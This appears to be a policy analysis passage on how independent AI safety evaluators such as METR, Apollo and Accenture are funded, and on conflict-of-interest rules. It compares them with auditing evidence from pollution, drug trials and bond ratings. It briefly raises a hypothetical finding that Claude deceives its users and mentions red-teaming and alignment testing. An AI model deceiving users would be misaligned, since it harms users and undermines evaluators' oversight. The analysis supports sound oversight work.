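On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after Sacks questioned METR's ties, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies are supposed to set up:

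1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

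The first layer includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission. Donors like Open Philanthropy had long paid people to study these dangers. Raji and others had warned that such dangers would crowd out bias and privacy, and Mascellino's account of the accord mentions neither. The incidents of 2026 are a more likely explanation for this focus than effective altruist influence, since the administration was attacking the movement that same month.

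The third layer gives outside evaluators a recognised role. If companies also follow the fourth layer, an evaluator's report would go to directors with the authority to act on it. That would be a significant gain for evaluators who now deal mainly with a company's staff.

But the accord is voluntary, and it allows for future laws without requiring any. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. An evaluator that a company chooses and can dismiss is consistent with Sacks's view that safety is the developers' job.

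Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a rule about who may pay the evaluator or what would make it independent. Either METR, which relies on donations, or Accenture, which Anthropic pays, could be the evaluator.

On 15 October Anthropic cited the accord when it announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. The accord probably did not cause this decision, because Amodei had promised such access earlier in September, but it made the decision easier to defend. Anthropic was under attack for its links to METR and could now point out that the president had asked it to use outside evaluators.

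### London and Brussels

METR has closer formal ties to European governments. It lists the UK AI Security Institute as a partner and a donor. It also has a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. The contract covers ways to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and Sacks calls fears of this kind a panic.

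METR has not published the amount of either payment, though it calls the European contract a small part of its income. The payments are better evidence of METR's standing than of its finances, because two governments that had their own experts, or could afford to hire them, chose to pay for METR's help.

The British government has faced a similar charge. Politico's 2023 article stated that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The government still built up its institute, supported METR, and paid for some of Epoch AI's evaluations. In November 2026, a parliamentary committee requested METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, which suggests that British politicians wanted more of METR's work.

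The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, about four months before Lutnick renamed the US institute, and the UK institute kept working with outside evaluators. A new name is therefore poor evidence that a government has turned against evaluators or their donors.

The two capitals' attitudes to effective altruism are only one possible reason for the difference. The AI Office has a law to enforce and must find ways to judge companies' claims about risk, whereas the Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments and needs less outside help. Washington can also draw on national laboratories and intelligence agencies that neither London nor Brussels can match. The quarrel over Anthropic is also mainly American, involving the company's military customers, its rivals and a president who does not want AI development to slow.

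European support may not be permanent either. A new British government could cut the institute's budget, and a European politician could object to paying an American nonprofit whose donors include American technology investors. If METR lost this support, it could easily replace the money but not the official recognition.

### Documented and possible effects

No government is publicly known to have ended a contract or partnership with METR, Apollo or Epoch because of who funds them. The clearest political setbacks in Washington were the end of Biden's reporting rule and the threatened cuts at the institute. Both affected official safety testing in general and came more than a year before the campaign against METR.

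The criticism may have done damage that leaves no record. An American official might decide not to invite METR to a meeting, or a company that wants favours from the White House might prefer an accounting or consulting firm with no links to effective altruism. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture in September 2026, while officials were attacking the movement. The timing is consistent with such a motive, but Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to want a large firm, since METR has only a few dozen staff. Anthropic gave METR more access the next month.

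The lack of any visible loss of standing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because evaluators had so little official standing in Washington to lose. The test would come if Congress made the accord's third layer compulsory. Lawmakers would then have to define independence, and their definition could affect evaluators differently. A rule against payment by developers would help METR and hurt Apollo. A rule against donors who own shares in a developer could exclude Epoch, which gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving, and could cause trouble for METR unless it checked its supporters' holdings. If Congress instead let an agency approve evaluators, officials hostile to effective altruism could keep METR out without finding fault with its work.

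## The independence rules evaluators have written

Lawmakers who needed to define an independent evaluator could borrow from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, a common standard published by a group of evaluators, or Anthropic's criteria for the evaluators it works with. All three limit developers' influence over an evaluator's funding, but they are much vaguer about donors who own shares in a developer.

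### METR's reasonable outsider

METR's staff ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew about all their ties would trust a risk assessment materially less. Before answering, they write down what each person with a potential conflict contributed to the work. METR has also committed to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

This approach can cover ties that nobody thought to list in advance. A rule against owning shares would miss a researcher whose brother runs the team under assessment, but a reasonable outsider would object to that tie. Considering what each person contributes also makes sense, because a former Anthropic engineer who maintains METR's servers is less worrying than one who decides whether Anthropic's evidence is convincing.

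METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think. People who share a building with developers' employees may see friendships with them as more normal than a stranger would. METR could check its guesses by showing a few dozen members of the public the full list of conflicts from an old assessment, without names, and asking whether the conflicts made them trust the assessment less.

The question is also limited to staff. A foundation that supplies a third of METR's budget does no work on an assessment, so METR could answer honestly without considering what the foundation owns. METR's separate funding rules don't cover this either, since they exclude money from developers and their employees but not from other shareholders.

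### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit evaluator founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that now has twelve members. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a 19-page set of minimum conditions with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR included the checklist in its Frontier Risk Report.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to its work. Brundage and colleagues cite the standard as also requiring that payment not depend on the results and that evaluators disclose financial dependence. Evaluators can still charge developers under these rules, so both Apollo Research and METR could comply.

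The checklist's employment question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left a developer, recently advised one or hope to join one, and he gives an example of each. The economist Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but METR's checklist for that report does not mention his old job. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

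The job talks matter most because someone hoping for an offer has a clear reason to please the company, while a former employee may be fond of it or bitter about it. The whole assessment took only about two and a half full-time staff, so one person could affect it considerably. In METR's favour, Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as his source for the talks. METR's broad policy seems to have led it to disclose a fact that the checklist missed, though disclosure is a mild response when METR could have given the work to someone else.

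Scientific journals usually look further back. PNAS considers an author's competing interests from the 48 months before submission. A similar period in AEF-1 would have covered Cunningham's job and the other researcher's consulting, but not the job talks, which need a separate question.

AEF-1 also covers few family ties, since its questions about direct equity extend only to spouses, partners and dependants. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. No specific item on the checklist would catch any of this, though the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might if the brother applied it honestly.

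The ban on control covers only the developer under evaluation, not its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Either way, a rival's investment would be a reason to expect Goodfire to be harsh on OpenAI rather than lenient.

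### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, as developers began to promise embedded evaluations, the AI Evaluator Forum published stricter terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under these terms, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators they admit, have other significant commercial business with them, or offer them payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators must keep full editorial control and must mitigate conflicts of interest as well as disclose them.

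An evaluator owned by a rival developer would fail these conditions, although a minority stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire may not count as ownership. The condition about other business has more immediate effects. Apollo could sell its monitoring product, Watcher, to hundreds of ordinary companies, but a large sale to OpenAI would disqualify Apollo from working inside OpenAI. Accenture's existing business with Anthropic would probably disqualify it from working inside Anthropic.

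The signatories also want to protect evaluators from retaliation, partly through funding that continues after an unflattering report. This would help Apollo more than METR, because a developer cannot directly cut METR's income. METR has more reason to fear being denied access to the next model, which the letter does not specifically mention.

Developers could redact findings only within a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic had a broader right when METR published its assessment in November, because it was allowed to redact any non-public information.

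### The criteria in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Other team members may keep their shares if they disclose them. Apollo's own rule is stricter and bars anyone there with a financial interest in a developer from taking part in evaluating it.

The distinction between direct and indirect equity matters because many people own shares in AI companies through a pension or an index fund. An auditor with $100,000 in a fund that has 2% of its assets in one developer has $2,000 invested in that developer, an amount few readers would care about. Brundage and colleagues admit that the rules for such cases need more work.

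They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let someone who recently left a developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. The paper concedes that the lead auditor might then be a front for the subcontractor, so it suggests that lead auditors sign their findings.

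An auditor may take a developer's money but should not depend heavily on any one client. Other professions often cap each client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Only five AI developers signed the White House accord in September, and an auditor that worked only for those five, in equal amounts, would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher cap, or that auditors could find other customers.

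### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company under evaluation or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture could take a large fee from the company and still meet the requirement for financial independence, because it has so many other clients. It would have more trouble meeting the Forum's condition about other business.

The operational part is hard to apply to anyone who works inside a developer. METR's team, for example, could hardly do its job at Anthropic without the company's equipment and internal tools. The criterion makes more sense if it means the evaluator as a whole could keep operating without Anthropic.

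### One evaluator under each set of rules

Suppose an evaluator with a $10 million budget takes no money from developers. A foundation that keeps half its assets in one developer's shares gives the evaluator $4 million a year. The evaluator is about to assess that developer, and one researcher on the team left the developer ten months ago and has sold all her shares.

| Rules | The foundation's gift | The former employee |
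|---|---|---|
| METR's policy | Outside the question about staff, though the general promise to disclose conflicts could cover it | Depends on how outsiders would see her role |
| AEF-1 | No specific question | Allowed, because she has left |
| The AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Disclose and mitigate if it counts as a conflict | Disclose and mitigate if it counts as a conflict |
| Brundage and colleagues | Arguably an indirect conflict to disclose | Cooling-off period, or a narrow technical role |
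| Anthropic's criteria | Outside the ban on the evaluator's own equity | No equity left to object to |

The evaluator has no developer income, so it meets every limit on payment. The rules differ most on the researcher. She could lead the assessment under AEF-1, but would probably have to wait or take a smaller role under the criteria in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

None of these provisions clearly excludes the foundation's money. At most the evaluator would have to disclose the shareholding, and it would usually decide for itself whether the holding was relevant. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 therefore lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The limit of 10% or 15% on income from one client does not cover donors, so it would not rule out a gift that made up 40% of the evaluator's income.

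If the developer instead offered the evaluator $100,000 for its work and the foundation owned no shares, METR's practice would be to refuse the money, but the other rules would generally allow it. In the original example, a 25% fall in the developer's shares would cost the evaluator $500,000, or 5% of its budget (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25), if the foundation cut its gift in proportion to its losses. It seems odd that the rules barely address this case, where the evaluator has more at stake. There is still some reason to treat fees more strictly, because a developer can withdraw a fee to punish an evaluator but cannot use a fall in its own share price to hurt only the evaluator.

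### Evaluators judging themselves

Bak-Coleman has a broader objection that a better checklist would not resolve. He points to billionaires who fund both AI companies and the charities behind evaluators, and to staff who move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The Forum's members also write the standard by which they call themselves independent, and in his view asserting independence does not make anyone independent.

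Some of the people involved have ties to several of these organisations. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which supports METR. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded an AI underwriting company. He also signed the Forum's letter and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Staff from METR, Apollo, Epoch AI and Transluce contributed to that paper too, so evaluators helped write most of the rules that would apply to them.

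Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that the structure matters more than any individual's actions or intentions. This slightly overstates the case, because a researcher who has sold her shares has removed one real incentive, and an outsider who learns this has good reason to trust her more.

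His point about self-certification is stronger, and it does not depend on proof that anyone softened a report. Evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist about themselves, and METR's accurate "No" about a colleague in job talks shows how little readers can learn from a truthful answer. People from well outside effective altruism signed the letter, including Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They endorsed conditions for evaluators in general, without confirming that METR or Transluce meets them.

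Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want someone to study the quality of auditors' work and publish the results. But they suggest that AI companies and philanthropists help pay for this, so evaluators and the people checking them could end up with the same funders.

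### The shortage of experts

The main argument for allowing evaluators to have ties to AI companies is that strict rules might leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and that former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell their shares quickly.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation to stop evaluators from growing too close to a company over repeated assessments. METR's small staff would make this difficult. It lists 25 technical staff and has six people with access at Anthropic, so it could form only four teams of that size even if everyone took a turn. If it excluded everyone who had worked for a developer or had close friends at one, it might struggle to form two.

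Bak-Coleman cites rules from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology that let a panel member with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule, a former Anthropic engineer could explain to a METR team how Anthropic trains its models and leave the conclusions to others. METR would then need only a few people without ties rather than a whole team.

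Developers are partly responsible for the shortage. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that people who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. A university group that never gets deep access to a frontier model cannot gain the experience needed to evaluate one. The paper also cites evidence that auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that organisations from the Global South rarely take part.

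The shortage is a good reason to let people with ties contribute, but not to leave those ties out of a report, because disclosing them excludes nobody. It doesn't justify withholding information about donors either, since donors need no technical skill. An evaluator could name every donor who supplies more than a tenth of its budget and state whether that donor holds shares in the company it is assessing. Epoch AI already publishes its larger donors' names and usually the amounts, so it would only need to add the shareholdings. METR would also have to start publishing amounts and ask pooled funds such as Longview's whose money they were passing on.

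## What other fields show about who pays the auditor

Evaluators' own rules are strictest about money from developers. Research on pollution control, medicine and finance mostly supports that caution, but very little of it concerns donors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly pollution audits for some of the dirtiest plants. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, the system had sensible safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for false reports.

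*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average for a pollution audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

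The researchers and the regulator tested a different system over two years. Of 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
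3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some plants still audited under the old rules, which let the researchers check the auditors' readings. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

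The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed a suspiciously large number of plants just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

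Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

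An honest report posed the greatest risk to the plants that polluted most. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities, compared with under 10% for plants slightly over the limit. This partly supports the ControlAI adviser's argument that evaluations reduce danger only if the law punishes failure. An honest report on an AI model might change less, because most places have no regulator ready to act on it.

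### Choosing the auditor and paying it

The Gujarat experiment cannot show that pooled payment works by itself, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a pool paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would still get more work. Without repeat measurements, an auditor might keep a higher fee or pass it back to the plant as a kickback.

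There is some evidence that the other parts mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when pay for accuracy began. The researchers did not randomise that change, so something else that happened at the same time may have caused the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors at plants under the old rules became more accurate after a recent repeat check.

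The pool was also unusual because Duflo and colleagues filled it with money raised for the study, and the polluters paid nothing into it. This made the payer more like a donor than like the industry fund that some people propose for AI. But this donor had no stake in any plant and assigned auditors at random.

A laboratory experiment, reported in Pensamiento and Valdés's *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, comes closer to separating the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying. Participants played suppliers and the auditors who judged their treatment of workers and similar practices. Some suppliers had to click a button to pay while the auditor looked at a waiting screen, so that it was obvious who paid the fee (described in the online appendix). Auditors were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially when the evidence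 pointed to bad practices. Payment alone made no difference. The lenient auditors did not think better of the supplier that had picked them, so they seem to have been returning a favour.

Data from real factories are less reassuring about payment. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of factories' working conditions and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and the researchers' interviews suggested that buyers did not base this decision on how well the factory behaved. This makes it less likely that auditors recorded fewer violations because the factories that paid were better. Real auditors may also hope for future business from a supplier, an incentive that a short experiment cannot easily reproduce.

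METR's position at Anthropic differs from both, because Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it. If the laboratory result carries over, being chosen by the company matters more than being paid by it, so METR's refusal of fees addresses the less important problem. The result may not carry over, because the experiment mainly compared auditors who were chosen and paid with auditors who were only paid, and an evaluator that takes no fee may feel it owes the company less.

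The factory study also found that audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had inspected the same supplier before. This is a reason to take METR's friendships at Anthropic seriously and to rotate embedded evaluators. But frequent rotation gives evaluators less time to understand the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer is at least as hard to understand as a set of accounts.

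### Drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence on how funding relates to results. In 2017, Cochrane, a nonprofit network that assesses medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review combining 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

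The review reports risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the manufacturer's studies would.

| Outcome in manufacturers' studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product works well | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
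| Conclusion agrees with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked, low on conclusions and very low on harms. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show anything.

Manufacturers' studies were no worse than the others by the usual measures of sound method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader using a standard checklist would have missed the bias. Anyone who relies on a checklist such as AEF-1 to establish that an evaluator is independent could make the same mistake.

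Comparisons of this kind can mislead because companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to do well, or test them against weak alternatives. The results would then look biased even if every trial was run honestly. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided most of this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials against Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

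Overall, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Differences in dosage, trial length or patients did not explain the gap. Most of it arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

Even if every published trial was honest, the published record could still mislead because the disappointing trials were missing. AI evaluations can have the same problem, whoever pays for them. METR's Frontier Risk Report was open to it despite donor funding, because companies could withdraw in secret. On this evidence, an evaluator that accepts fees but can always publish might be more trustworthy than one that takes no fees but whose findings can be withheld.

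Mixed funding may slightly reduce bias toward the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those where industry shared the cost. But companies may share costs more often when they are less sure of a product, so the difference may not be due to the other funders.

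### Enron and bond ratings

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its true finances. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. Tech Policy Press argues that Andersen ignored the deception to avoid upsetting a valuable client. One scandal cannot show how common such behaviour is, but it shows why it matters if evaluators such as Accenture or Apollo also do other business with a developer.

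Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that compulsory fees from companies pay for the board. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, restricted the other services an auditor could sell to a client and required more disclosure of those services.

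But companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the commission supported mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. By refusing fees, METR therefore goes further than American law requires of accountants. Accountants, however, answer to a board that inspects their work, and METR has no equivalent.

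Bond ratings are a rare case in which evaluations can be compared before and after a change in who pays for them. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P, which had charged investors, followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P switched, after which S&P's rose to match. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest.

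Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and found that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively better at predicting defaults. He attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the borrower. But the same arrangement did great harm before the 2008 financial crisis, because a bank that did not get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another.

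Bonsall's argument is the best one for letting developers pay, because evaluators badly need private information. But the argument is weaker for AI than for bonds, since METR has obtained confidential records from several developers without charging any of them.

### How little is known about donors

In all these cases the payer wanted a particular verdict on its own product, factory or debt. A foundation that funds METR has no model of its own being evaluated, and its shareholdings and its fears about AI may lead it to favor opposite verdicts. None of the studies above measured either kind of influence.

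Most of this research could not have detected bias from funders outside industry, because it treats their money as the neutral standard. Cochrane compared industry-sponsored studies with studies that had "other sources of sponsorship". *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of industry-supported reviews recommended a new drug without reservation, against 22% of the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. It put reviews with charitable funding and reviews with no funding in the same group, so a bias among charities would not have shown up. Oostrom concentrated on financial incentives because it is clear which drug a manufacturer wants to win. It is much harder to say which result a government or university wants.

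One study suggests that removing industry money may not remove bias from research. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at research on cholesterol drugs done before trials in people. The average benefit was more than twice as large in the 23 studies with only non-industry funding as in those with industry money. One possible explanation is that academic researchers needed striking results to get published, while companies needed to know whether a drug was worth developing. Only three of the studies had industry funding alone, and the result is not evidence about donors' beliefs.

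The evidence on philanthropic or ideological funders is therefore thin. Kalkar and colleagues warn that AI evaluation is open to "industry and ideological capture", but they don't measure ideological capture, and they list ideological conflicts among the subjects that need more research. They suggest that lawmakers, not evaluators, should decide which risks call for regulation. Critics who say that donors have biased METR's findings cannot cite a body of research like the one on drug companies, though METR also cannot cite research showing that donor money is harmless.

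There may be too few AI evaluations to show soon whether funding affects their conclusions. Suppose 50% of the reports from one group of evaluators favour the developer, and different funding raises this to 64% in another group, as in the drug studies. A researcher would need roughly 200 reports from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2026 study of system cards found only about 166 outside evaluations in total.

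Evaluators could still borrow methods that work no matter who pays. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements would have exposed an auditor who exaggerated pollution as readily as one who hid it. Similarly, a second evaluator with different donors could repeat a random fifth of METR's tests. But a model's abilities are harder to measure than pollution. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so uncertain that two honest evaluators could have disagreed widely.

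Advance registration would be cheaper. Before starting work, an evaluator could publicly record the developer, the question and the date, so that readers could later count the evaluations that were never published. Developers might object to revealing that an unreleased model exists, but the entry could stay sealed until the model's release. Readers could also see from the register which questions donors had paid the evaluator to ask, even when the answers were dull.

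## Payment by developers, industry pools and governments

Repeat tests and public registers could make evaluations more reliable, but someone would still have to pay for the evaluations. Developers and governments have begun to pay on a larger scale, and two researchers have proposed an industry fund. Each of these funding sources would make evaluators less dependent on donors but bring its own conflict of interest.

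### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists tasks including red-teaming models (attacking them to find weaknesses), testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

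Anthropic chose the evaluator, will pay it directly and can presumably stop paying. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic is paying directly because the pooled or government money it would prefer does not yet exist. That may be true for embedded evaluators, though governments already pay for other kinds of testing.

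The large business that Accenture had already built on Anthropic's models may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to train about 30,000 people. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* reports that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a rollout that Amodei called "our largest ever deployment". Anthropic also announced that the two companies would jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design products for particular industries.

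Accenture therefore buys Anthropic's models, helps other businesses adopt them and judges whether they are safe. A finding that Claude deceives its users would be awkward for a firm that recommends Claude to its clients. As a big customer, Accenture has some bargaining power that METR lacks. It could use this to demand better access, but it has much less reason to use it to publish harsh reports about a product it helps to sell.

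Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Accenture is surely worth more than $15 billion, so a rise of that size adds over $1 billion to its value. Investors seem to have valued the deal at more than the minimum Accenture expects to spend on it. Prices in extended trading can reverse the next morning, but the reaction gives Accenture's managers a reason, largely unrelated to the fee, to keep Anthropic happy.

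Accenture's own $1 billion adds to the pressure, because the firm can earn it back only if developers keep hiring it, and there are very few frontier developers. A report that embarrassed Anthropic might put off Google and OpenAI as well. Accenture could also lose business through a reputation for leniency if governments or insurers came to rely on its reports, but its customers are currently the developers.

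The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on the day of the announcement, with more than 100 signatories. Accenture would probably fail the letter's condition about other business. Another condition, that developers admit several evaluators and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ, could partly remedy this. Anthropic has since let in METR, so readers may eventually be able to compare the conclusions of a consultant that sells services around Claude with those of a nonprofit that takes no fee. Accenture could help by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from the staff who sell those services and by not tying the evaluators' pay to the partnership's revenue.

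### What $200 million a year could buy

Anthropic alone expects to invest $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024. METR has grown since then, so a comparison with its recent fundraising is fairer. It raised $71 million in six months of 2026, enough to last nearly five years at the $15 million budget it had hoped for that year. Anthropic's expected five-year investment is 14 times the amount METR raised.

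METR's money is for METR itself, whereas "building capacity" could include computing power and Anthropic's own staff as well as payments to Accenture. That spending is also expected, not contracted. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and computing, $200 million would pay for 400 evaluators for a year. Brundage and colleagues guessed that only a few hundred people worldwide did such work full time.

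Embedded evaluation could use that many people, but more funding cannot quickly increase the number of experienced evaluators. Accenture will have to train evaluators or hire them from organisations such as METR. Hiring them with a developer's money could weaken the donor-funded evaluators that readers have more reason to trust.

Developers also pay for outside work on a much smaller scale. Anthropic launched a $5 million grant programme for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing. The programme also offers model access and technical support, and the researchers work independently to build open-source tests that any developer can use. Donors focused on catastrophe may neglect this subject, so a developer's grant can fill a gap. A researcher who hopes for a second grant has a mild incentive to favour Anthropic, but bias in an open-source test is hard to hide for long because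 anyone can run the test on Claude and on rival models.

### Auditors by the end of December

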